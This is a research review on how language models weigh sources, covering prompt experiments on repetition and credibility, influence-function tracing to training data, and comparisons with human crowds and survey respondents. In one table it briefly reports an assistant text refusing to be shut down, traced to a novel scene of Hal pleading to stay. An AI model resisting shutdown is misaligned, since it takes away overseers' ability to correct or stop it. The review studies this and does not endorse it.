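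Developers also tend to specify conduct rather than knowledge. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines its intended persona with a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, safety and relationships. Instructions like these can make a model more careful about what it claims, but it still depends on its sources for facts such as the height of a mountain.

The separation isn't perfect. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues think the model sometimes simulates the Assistant as a human being. Or the model may have taken the explanation from human writers, along with their point of view.

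A character can also bring beliefs that its developers never chose. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most companies other than Anthropic have made almost no effort to give their assistant a coherent personality. These companies ask for something cheerful, helpful and harmless to their reputation, and leave the model to infer what kind of person behaves that way. If people like that in the training text tend to share certain opinions or mistakes, the assistant may acquire them.

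The character can also change. Lu and colleagues found that requests for practical help kept the models close to their usual persona, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature drew them away from it. They studied harmful and bizarre replies rather than factual mistakes. But if the persona affects which sources count, a model could answer the same factual question differently after a long, emotional conversation than at the start of a new one.

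## How models weigh conflicting documents in a prompt

Researchers cannot easily measure how much weight a chatbot gives to the sources it learned from, because they rarely know what each source wrote or how often. They can avoid this problem by placing documents in the prompt. They then decide who makes each claim and how many times it appears, and can change one while keeping the other fixed. If the facts are invented, the model cannot have remembered the answer. Conflicting documents are also common in practice, since many chatbots search the web and answer from pages that disagree.

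### Institutions and individuals

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, building, event or the like, identical except for one entry. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model had to choose between the two dates, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. They then attributed the tables to invented sources, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights or a social media user with a random name, and measured how much the probability of answer *A* changed:

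$$SP=P(A\mid\text{sources named})-P(A\mid\text{no sources named})$$

The subtraction removes any bias towards a particular date. The researchers also showed the tables in both orders, since many models favour an answer because of its position.

Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. When both tables had sources, the models overall preferred government, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation. This preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just responding to the larger number.

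The size of the preference depends on the alternative. For Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, having any source mattered much more than having an official one. Naming a government source raised the probability of that source's answer by 29.6 percentage points when the competing table had no source, but by only 3.4 points when the competing source was a social media user.

### Repetition and credibility

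Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media claim extra support in three ways, while still including the government's table only once. The figures show how far each change moved the average model from its original preference.

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 |
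| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |

Whenever the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media claim. In Gemma-3-4B, repeating one user's table shifted the preference by 33.2 points, turning the government's 3.4-point lead into a lead of about 30 points for the user. When the second user's name appeared without a second table, the models still preferred the government.

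A model that counted independent sources would shift more when a second user is named than when one user's table is repeated, because only the second user might be a new source. The small shift for two names on one table is defensible, since one user may have copied the other, but the 30-point shift for a repeated table has no similar justification. Training to predict text may cause it, because a statement that has already appeared twice in a document may well appear again, whether or not it is true. People similarly judge a statement more accurate if they have heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

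Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but restored the original ranking only in the largest Llama model. Finetuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and added an instruction to consider credibility. This cut the effect of repetition by 78% in conflicts between governments and social media users, although the training examples included only newspapers and named individuals.

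### What a copy is worth

A second report should count for less the more likely it is to share the first report's mistakes. If a yes-or-no claim starts with even odds and any single report is right 65% of the time, each independent report in favour multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35. Three independent reports in favour therefore raise the probability to 86%, while three copies of one report leave it at 65%.

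*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) also calculates the cases in between, where reports from one source share some but not all errors. The correlation in the table measures how closely one report's correctness tracks another's, and the last column applies the paper's values to the same claim.

| Correlation between reports | Three agreeing reports are worth | Probability that the claim is true |
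|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

A program that ignores these correlations becomes more overconfident as reports accumulate. In simulations for *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a formula that treated all reports as independent produced ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. They contained it 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% with 32 reports derived from the same evidence.

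Some recent models can make the correct adjustment. Shao and colleagues told models which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reports almost exactly the weights in the table, while Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three perfectly correlated reports as worth 2.9 independent ones. Opus and Sol had reasoning switched on and Haiku did not, which may explain the difference. Web pages rarely come with such information. Telling models to count each source once is no substitute, because it made Opus and Sol less accurate when reports from the same source were independent.

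Without such an explanation, models differ in how they respond to repetition and to the names of sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether models accept claims in news reports. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of claims when they appeared in a single report, none when one outlet published three copies, and 71% when the three copies came from three outlets. In this test, the outlets' names affected its answers but repetition alone did not, unlike in the experiment with tables. Both affected phi4's answers. A version of Gemini Pro changed little across the three conditions, accepting 64%, 61% and 76% of claims. But when a note stated that the copies had one source, it rejected every claim, including true ones, even though it accepted most claims from a single report without a note.

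### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, used documents closer to what a web search returns. They had GPT-4o write texts about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan and fan fiction. It also wrote conspiratorial texts with no named source. In the prompts, the researchers labelled the documents with their supposed web addresses, mixed in unrelated pages, and told the model being tested to discard less trustworthy sources.

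The test has three tasks. When only an unreliable document answers the question, the model should reply "I don't know". When a reliable and an unreliable document contradict each other, it should give the reliable one's answer. When it writes a factual summary from both kinds of document, it should leave out anything that only the unreliable one contains. The table shows the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and any reliable one came from Britannica.

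| Model | Reasons before answering | Only fan fiction has the answer | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | No | 99.8% | 14.0% | 79.0% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 98.3% | 4.2% | 26.2% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | Yes | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do much better on all three tasks, but the advantage is consistent only for contradictions. Most reasoning models still repeated fan fiction when nothing else in the prompt answered the question, and o3 included more of it in its summaries than GPT-4o did. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

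A weighted vote would produce the same contrast. Fan fiction with a very small weight would lose to an encyclopedia that contradicts it, but would still determine the answer when no other document addresses the question. To answer "I don't know" in that case, a model would have to ignore sources below a minimum level of trust, and the instruction to discard untrustworthy sources rarely had that effect.

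The models could identify the better sources when the researchers asked them directly. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source and that it should use the document only with caution, perhaps if another source supported it. No other source did, but the final summary still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" from the fan fiction.

Gemini also made a milder error on real news articles into which the researchers had inserted contradictory details, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. It wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy than the one from an unknown source, but still answered "I don't know". It failed to answer correctly for 24% of these article pairs, but that includes the 22% for which it declined to answer, so it rarely repeated the unreliable article's version.

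Other studies have found the same gap between judging information and using it. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models proposed answers to logic problems. Models that rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when asked to solve the problem. With medical evidence, a model may recognise that two reports describe the same trial and still count them as independent support (*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, 2026). A model's opinion of a source is therefore weak evidence of how much it relies on that source. Schuster and colleagues found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model called one source more credible but favoured the other when answering.

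### Reporting disagreement or picking a side

Unlike a vote, which shows only which side won, a written answer can also mention the losing side. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether it does. A language model splits the answer into individual claims and labels each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is the share of claims that are conflicted, so lower is better.

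A document also counts as supporting a claim if it supports only part of it. Suppose some documents recommend a vaccine for everyone and others warn people with severe allergies against it. The documents conflict on the claim that everyone should have the vaccine, but both groups support the claim that most people should have it and some with severe allergies should not.

Liu and colleagues gave three models web pages that disagreed about contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. On average, 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4-Mini's reports were conflicted, compared with 53% for GPT-5.4-Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. Asking the models to acknowledge disagreement lowered these figures by no more than two percentage points. With more detailed instructions, Qwen3-32B's figure rose to 56%.

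These figures probably overstate how often the models silently picked a side. A report that attributes one view to one page and the opposite view to another is balanced, but the method may split it into two conflicted claims. Detailed instructions to attribute every view could therefore make a report fairer but worsen its score.

A second score hints at which side the models took. It is the number of documents that contradict a claim divided by the number that either support or contradict it, averaged over all claims. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 0.146. Since about half of its claims were conflicted, at most about 28% of the relevant documents can have contradicted those claims on average. The model mostly wrote claims that more documents supported than contradicted, as we would expect if it took a vote among the documents, though a careful writer might do the same.

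Following the majority of documents can also introduce errors. Liu and colleagues had models answer TruthfulQA questions using web pages, told them where the pages conflicted with their answers, and let them answer again. Accuracy rose by one to four percentage points, depending on the model. But one model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, not chewing it. After the feedback, it switched to the wrong answer because several seemingly authoritative pages said that chewing gum was illegal. The method treats all documents as equally reliable, so its feedback does not help a model discount such pages.

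### Documents in view and sources in memory

These tests put competing claims side by side and usually name their sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that in pretraining, models learn mostly from unsorted documents without source labels and rarely see two on the same subject together, so they have to recognise types of source mainly by style. A model might therefore favour a government registry in a prompt without having given official documents extra weight during training. The experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that a source's reliability can affect how much a model learns from it, but it used artificial tags as sources. Repetition may also work differently in training and in prompts, since a fact that occurs often in the training data changes the model's parameters many times, whereas a repeated table in a prompt gives the model more text to copy from.

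Information in the prompt can also reduce the influence of what the model would have answered from memory. Kawada and Kellis measured this by comparing a model's probabilities before and after it saw a proposed answer. Their formula for the odds of the proposed answer against an alternative amounts to

$$\text{final odds}=(\text{original odds})^{w}\times\text{effect of the proposal}$$

Bayes' rule requires *w* to be 1, but in arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65. In one example, a calculator gives 137 for a sum whose correct answer is 127. Suppose the model originally gave 127 four times the probability of 137. If *w* is 0.4, that lead shrinks to 1.7 to 1 before the calculator's answer adds any support for 137.

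In the study of officially corrected errors, models nearly always chose the correction when the prompt labelled it as one, but they did little better than chance when answering from memory. A model's ability to use a label in the prompt therefore doesn't show that it gave the correction any extra weight during training.

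## Tracing answers to training documents

The surest way to test whether an answer depends on a particular training document would be to delete the document, retrain the model and ask the question again. Doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation, so researchers instead estimate the effect of deleting a document, count how many documents mention a fact, or look for answers that reproduce a document word for word.

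### How influence functions work

Influence functions estimate how much likelier an answer would become if the training data contained one more copy of a given document. Starting from the finished model, researchers work out which way each parameter would move if the model trained on the document a little longer. They also work out how a small movement of each parameter would change the probability of the answer. A document that pushes the parameters in a direction that makes the answer likelier gets a positive score. A correction allows for the rest of the training data, because parameters that many other predictions depend on won't move as far. In symbols,

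$$\text{influence of } d\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\log p(\text{answer})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\log p(d)$$

where *n* is the number of training documents and ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one for each parameter. *H*, the Hessian, measures how quickly predictions on the training data get worse as the parameters move away from their current values. A score of 1 means that another copy of the document would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. A score of 0.1 means that it would multiply it by about 1.1.

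In the mountain example, four of the ten sources gave the correct height, so a model that only counts sources gives that answer a probability of 40%. One more source that agrees would raise the probability to 5/11, or about 45%, which adds 0.13 to its logarithm. For this model, the formula reduces to 1/*k* − 1/*n*, where *k* of the *n* sources give the answer. The result here is 0.15, close to the actual change of 0.13. With 4,000 sources out of 10,000, the influence of each is only 0.00015. So if a model answers by counting sources, no single document should have much influence on an answer that many sources give, and if all the sources agree, the influence of each is zero.

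For a model with billions of parameters, *H* has billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. One common approximation, EK-FAC, treats the model's layers as if they were independent.

### Many passages, few of them important

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to score millions of 512-token training passages for their influence on particular pieces of text. It covered four research models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

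In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages had between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the text. An even spread would give them 1%, so the influence was concentrated, but 1% of several million passages is still tens of thousands. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage scored above 1 for any of the eight texts that the researchers plotted. They conclude that the model learned these responses from the combined contributions of many passages. They call the percentages crude because the calculation leaves out passages with negative influence, and they suspect that the true concentration is higher.

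The kind of passage that mattered changed with the size of the model.

| Text that the model completed | An influential passage at 810 million parameters | An influential passage at 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant's refusal to be shut down | Church history that shares the word "existing" | A scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay |
| A sum about a girl who sells clips | A court case about clips on a lift | A worked calculation of some girls' average number of friends |
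| A joke answer naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A blog post about the band Nickelback, which the answer also mentions | A satire about Brexit |
| The statement that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index | An economics text that names the index | An economics text that names the index |

In the first three rows, the small model drew on passages with the same words, while the large one drew on passages with a similar theme. Model size also mattered when the text was translated. English passages had almost no influence on the Korean and Turkish versions in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

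In the first three rows, none of the passages in the last column contains the model's answer, so a tally of answers cannot explain those responses. A tally explains the inflation example better. Grosse and colleagues found that for simple facts, the 100 most influential passages often contained the information needed, regardless of model size.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this difference in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 math problems, such as finding the slope of a line between two points, to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on each response.

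For the smaller model, at least one of the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions. The figure was 30% for the larger model, whose questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer in such documents only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The collection did contain answers, though. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, other documents contained steps of the solution but had little influence.

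The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to explain a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that calculated a slope in code or gave the formula. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas most factual questions each drew on different documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many examples and apply them to new numbers, which would let a model correctly do a calculation that nobody has written down.

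The factual results give only limited support to voting, because documents containing the answer filled just 30 of the 20,000 places in the smaller model's 40 lists. The model must have learned something else from the other influential documents, perhaps about the subject or the form of the answer, unless their scores were noise. However, the five million documents were only a sample of the training data, which left out many documents that state these facts. The models also got half of the factual questions wrong, and there is less reason to expect the right answer in the documents that influenced a wrong one.

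In the larger model, the influence of training documents was slightly less concentrated for factual answers than for mathematical ones, the opposite of what we would expect if factual answers came from a few specific documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it. They also say the difference may be noise, because the top document for the mathematical question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

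### How far to trust the estimates

All these findings depend on how well the scores predict how a model would behave without the documents. Some tests are encouraging. When Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents from a model's finetuning data and retrained it, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed documents at random. *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, also reports that removing the documents these methods select changes a model's factual predictions the most.

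Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame both the approximations and the definition of influence, since a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour correspondingly. Grosse and colleagues had already accepted that their scores are a poor match for full retraining. The scores instead approximate a smaller adjustment, in which the model is adjusted to fit the document while staying close to its current state. They therefore expect to miss cases where a document contributed to a large reorganisation of the network during training.

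Retraining can test the method more directly if the models are small. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues took a training text and removed every sentence with a particular property, such as a grammatical pattern or a statement of one fact. They trained one model on the full text and another on what was left, and checked whether only the first had learned the pattern or fact. Then they tested whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property. A high score therefore shows that a document is probably related to the answer, but it doesn't show that the document supplied the answer.

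Sindlinger and colleagues also point out that measuring one document at a time can miss the effect of a group. This is a serious problem for detecting votes. If a model answers by majority vote, and 6,000 documents give one answer while 4,000 give another, deleting any single document won't change the model's answer, but deleting 2,001 from the larger group will.

Estimates also get worse as more documents state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues finetuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. If 50 documents taught a fact, a perfect method would rank them as the top 50. With one document per fact, EK-FAC found the right one 70% of the time. With 50, it placed only 45% of them in the top 50. The accuracy of another method, TRAK, fell from about 90%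 to below 10%.

Part of the problem is that the usual measure of prediction error gives each token a weight of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already assigns to it. If the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the key word with 99% probability, that word has a weight of only 0.01, and less informative words nearby can outweigh it. Yu and colleagues removed this weight and scored each document by its highest-scoring tokens alone. The share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and the test. Earlier studies that used the standard measure may therefore have missed many documents that state well-known facts, for which a model would have the most answers to combine.

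### How often a fact appears

Counting documents avoids the difficulties of estimating influence, but it requires access to the whole training text. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers published its training text. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents that mentioned both halves of each fact, such as France and Paris.

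The model recalled a fact more often when more documents mentioned it. The correlation between the logarithm of the number of documents and the probability of recall was 0.93. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 documents to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

The document count is less useful for predicting recall of individual facts than of groups of facts. For English, the best simple rule was to predict that the model would know any fact with at least 108 documents, which was right 82% of the time. But the model knew roughly 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success would have been almost as accurate.

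There were also many exceptions in other languages. In Arabic, the model correctly recalled 209 facts that fell below that language's best cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to English documents about the same facts. This happened mainly with names and with questions that have few possible answers, such as which continent a country is on. Sources in one language can thus support an answer in another, though not reliably.

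These results are consistent with a vote among remembered sources, in which each document adds support for the answer it gives. But the outcome of a vote also depends on how many documents give competing answers. Suppose ten documents give the correct date for one event and none gives a wrong one, while 1,000 give the correct date for another event and 2,000 give the same wrong date. A model that takes a vote would get the first date right and the second wrong. A model that only needs repetition to remember things might do better on the second. Liu and colleagues did not count documents with wrong answers, and they counted any document that mentions both names, even one that denies the connection.

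Counting also cannot show that frequency causes recall, because facts about famous places come with many related facts that may help the model. Liu and colleagues say that establishing the cause would require changing the training text. Sindlinger and colleagues describe two 2026 studies that did this, one by Nadkarni and colleagues and one by Cohen and colleagues. Removing or anonymising mentions of the people and places in a fact made models less likely to learn it. Yet Nadkarni and colleagues found that joint mentions of the two names in a fact did not fully explain which facts a model learned. In an earlier study, Christoph and colleagues found that models correctly recalled some facts whose two names had no matched joint mention in the training text. They attributed this to related facts and to a tendency to give common answers.

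### When the order of names matters

If a model stored facts as claims and counted the support for each, it shouldn't matter which way round a fact is stated. He, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, using relations that work in both directions, such as marriage. They asked OLMo2-32B, a later and larger OLMo model, whether one person was married to another, then swapped the names and asked again.

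Where one name appeared at least 100,000 times in the training text and the other no more than about 1,000 times, the model recognised 70.9% of marriages when the more frequent name came first and 45.0% when it came second. When both names were frequent, the figures were 66.6% and 67.3%, not a statistically significant difference. Name order had a similar but smaller effect for siblings and twin towns, and almost none for neighbouring places.

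He and colleagues suspect that writers usually mention the famous person first, so the training data mostly states the fact in that order. They did not test this directly, because they counted how often individual names appear, not how often the marriages are mentioned. Since all the statements in the comparison were true, the result could also mean that the model is just more likely to answer yes when a sentence begins with a familiar name.

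Grosse and colleagues found a similar effect using a different method. They measured how much invented sentences would influence a model's completion of "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the name Zorald Pfaff. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the name came after the description. If the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, to about that of a sentence that contained the name but not the rest of the fact.

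This evidence fits Trask's version of voting, in which each document supports whatever text comes next in it, better than it fits a count of the people who believe a claim. A biography that says "Zorald Pfaff was the first president of Astrobia" shows what its author believes, but gives little support to the answer "Zorald Pfaff" when the question is "Who was the first president of Astrobia?" The evidence also fits a model that has memorised word sequences from a single text.

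### Word-for-word copying

Verbatim quotation looks like the clearest case of a model reproducing one person. Grosse and colleagues tested six famous passages that a model could complete, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*. The 100 most influential training passages for these quotations all contained nearly the same words, for every size of model they examined.

The researchers examined many ordinary responses from an AI assistant and could not identify a clear case where it had copied a whole sentence, or the flow of ideas in a whole paragraph, from a training passage. They searched for passages that shared many words with the response, which should catch even heavily reworded copies. But they searched only part of the training text, and say they could have missed subtler memorisation.

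To reproduce a long quotation, a model must be almost certain of every word. At temperature 1, a model that gives each correct token a probability of 99% will reproduce a 50-token passage about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, it will succeed about once in 200 attempts. Training on a text that appears in many places with the same wording can make the model this certain, particularly if the prompt includes enough of the opening to rule out other texts.

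Copying one author and taking a vote give the same result when nearly all the documents continue a passage the same way. Nearly every document that contains "Happy families are all alike" goes on to say that every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way, so a model that picks the most common continuation will reproduce Tolstoy's sentence exactly. This doesn't mean the model imitates Tolstoy more broadly, or that it would answer a new question as he would have.

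The quotation doesn't depend on a copy of the novel either. In the largest model, the most influential passage for it was a review of a different novel, *The Dinner*, that quotes the sentence. The review's score was only 0.009, so another copy of it would have made the quotation less than 1% more likely. This fits the counting example, where scores are low when nearly all the sources agree.

### Many documents with one origin

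The Tolstoy example also shows why influence spread over many documents is weak evidence of many independent sources. One person wrote the sentence, and everyone else copied it. To a researcher who knew only that a hundred passages had each contributed a little, the answer would seem to come from many writers.

The same can happen with mistakes, such as the misprinted mountain height that two sources copied from a third. In a model that counts documents, all three influence the wrong answer equally. Deleting the original from the training data would leave the copies in place, but if the original mistake had never been made, all three would have been correct. Whether the sources are independent depends on this second case, and influence functions estimate only the first. Frequency counts don't show whether sources are independent either, and a model that learns from repetition can gain confidence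 from copies, much as models do when the same table appears twice in a prompt.

It is fairly easy to find near-identical copies and count them as one, but harder to do this with reworded copies. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the 50 documents about each fact used different wording and examples, but all had the same origin because the researchers had invented the fact. On the real web, a date may pass from an encyclopedia into news articles, school essays and translations that share hardly any wording. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to their English questions in influential documents in languages such as Spanish and Portuguese, but we can't tell from a document's language where its author got the fact.

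A retraining experiment could remove an original and everything derived from it, just as Sindlinger and colleagues removed whole groups of sentences. The researchers would first have to work out who copied whom. They can decide this in advance for invented facts, but there may be no record of the copying for a date that has circulated on the web for twenty years.

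## Comparing model answers with crowds and individuals

Researchers can also ask a model and a group of people the same questions, without examining the training data. If the model combines many people's answers, its answers should be closer to the group's average than most individuals' answers are. A model that imitates a different writer each time should give answers that vary as much as people's do.

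### The number needed to beat

*Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Trott, 2024) compares GPT-4's judgements with those of small groups of people. Its "number needed to beat" is the smallest number of people whose average rating agrees with a larger group's judgement better than GPT-4's rating does.

He used four tasks in which people rate English words. In two of them, people rate how concrete a word is in a particular sense, such as "bow (ship)", and how positive or negative a word is. In the third, they rate how closely two uses of a word are related, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the last, they rate a word's iconicity, or how much it sounds like what it means.

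GPT-4 rated each item once at temperature 0. Trott recruited new participants and averaged the ratings of randomly chosen groups of different sizes. He then correlated GPT-4's ratings and the group averages with published ratings, which came from an average of 11 to 34 people per item. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings put the items in the same order.

| Task | Average person's correlation | GPT-4's correlation | Number needed to beat GPT-4 |
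|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 0.78 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Concreteness | 0.67 | 0.80 | 3 |
| Iconicity | 0.37 | 0.60 | 5 to 8, depending on the test |
| Positive or negative | 0.55 | 0.75 | 11 |

Some of these numbers are about what simple averaging would produce. If each person's rating is the item's true value plus an independent error, and everybody's errors are equally large, the average of *k* people has a correlation of

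$$r_k=\frac{r_1\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,r_1^2}}$$

where $r_1$ is one person's correlation. For concreteness, this gives 0.79 for two people and 0.84 for three. GPT-4's 0.80 falls between them, so it should take three people to beat it, as Trott found. For positive and negative words, however, the formula predicts three or four people, not 11. Perhaps the raters shared some errors, or a few rated very differently from the rest. The estimate is also shaky, because 142 participants rated 17 separate lists of words, or about eight people per list, so few lists can have supplied a group of 11. With a different type of correlation, no group beat GPT-4 on this task, and a single person matched it on relatedness.

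Trott tentatively concludes that GPT-4 reflects the judgement of more than one person, but not of a large crowd. But the number needed to beat does not measure how many people's answers the model combined. A model could average a million people and still score worse than the average of three participants if the million shared an error. About 30% of the participants did at least as well as GPT-4 on concreteness, so a model that imitated one of them would have a similar score.

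GPT-4 is unlikely to have simply memorised the ratings. The iconicity ratings came out in 2023, after this version's training data ended in September 2021, yet it took at least five people to beat GPT-4 on them. Its errors also differed from people's. For ratings of concreteness, adding GPT-4's ratings to those of a group of fewer than six people made the group's average more accurate.

### Predicting the average and predicting a person

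Many researchers now want models to stand in for particular people. They describe a person in the prompt, often with answers from earlier surveys, and ask the model how that person would answer a new question. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalyses such predictions from four datasets and compares them with the average of the other participants' answers to the same question, a prediction that uses no information about the person being predicted.

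| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Spread compared with people's | Differences between people explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 63% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 58% | 5.3% |
| SocSci210, a finetuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 49% | 1.8% |
| American election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 99% | 10.8% |

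Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but the studies calculate it differently, so scores are comparable only within a row. The spread is the median across questions. For the last column, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average human answer from both the real answers and the predictions. If support for a policy averages 60 on a 100-point scale and one person answers 80, that person's deviation is +20. The column shows how much of the variation in these deviations the model's predictions explain.

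An accuracy of 75% therefore requires no knowledge of individuals. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the average comes from other people's answers to the same question, and the models never saw those answers. The models still came close to the average. In the Megastudy, a set of 18 studies with shared participants, the model's average prediction for each question had a correlation of 0.77 with the average human answer.

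The models made some use of the descriptions. When Ahn and colleagues randomly shuffled the Megastudy predictions among participants, the share of differences explained fell from 4.4% to less than 0.04%.

The unexplained differences are mostly real. In Twin-2K-500, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations persisted. Most of this persistent variation was specific to a person and a question, as when somebody enjoys jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. Very little came from people who gave high or low answers in general. GPT-4.1-mini captured about a tenth of the part specific to a person and a question, whereas a person's own earlier answer captured 58%.

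The spread of the models' predictions in the table is too narrow to reproduce the variety of a population, but too wide for forecasting individuals. A forecaster who can explain only 4.4% of the variation in answers should stay close enough to the average that the forecasts vary about $\sqrt{0.044}$, or 21%, as much as the answers do. GPT-4.1's predictions varied 63% as much, so most of the differences it predicted between people did not appear in their answers. This helps explain why its predictions were less accurate than the plain average.

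Better descriptions help a little. In the Megastudy, the explained share rose from 0.1% with no description to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. A standard regression explained 9.0% using the same records, although it had the advantage of training on other people's answers to each question.

A few facts about a person may barely help to predict their answers. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave models eleven facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees, such as their age, education and position, and had the models fill in a questionnaire about work as each employee. Fourteen of the models return a probability for each point on the scale, and all fourteen predicted a person's answers less well than the frequencies of other employees' answers did. But a regression on the eleven facts improved on those frequencies by only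 1%, so even a model that used the facts perfectly might not have done much better than the frequencies.

### Near-unanimous groups

A model that fails to predict individuals may still predict how opinion divides within a group. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) tested this with two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, on abortion and on unauthorised immigrants. They told GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models to answer as a member of one of 395 groups, such as Hispanic Catholic men with a graduate degree. They recorded the probability each model gave to each possible answer, so the results don't depend on the sampling temperature.

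On abortion, GPT-4 gave more than 95% of the probability to a single answer for about 80% of the groups. In the survey, only 40% were that united. On immigration, GPT-4's answers were nearly unanimous for almost every group, compared with 30% of the groups in the survey. The true gap is probably larger, because the survey had only about 16 respondents per group and a group with one respondent is always unanimous. The largest Llama behaved like GPT-4. The smallest Llama's answers were less accurate but more varied.

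Li and colleagues suggest that models are trained to be right as often as possible. If 80% of a group holds one opinion and 20% holds another, a model that always gives the majority opinion will match a randomly chosen member 80% of the time. A model that gives each opinion in proportion to its support will match only 68% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining penalises a model for exaggerating the majority. It fits finetuning better, which all four models had undergone, because raters judge whole answers.

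Some scoring methods also reward models for agreeing with the majority. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2026) treats a model as one more participant. One score is how often the model agrees with most people about 4,407 statements. If, for each statement, 70% of people gave the majority answer, the average person would score 70%, while a model that always gave the majority answer would score 100%. A second score uses a separate question about what most people think, which someone with unusual opinions can still answer correctly.

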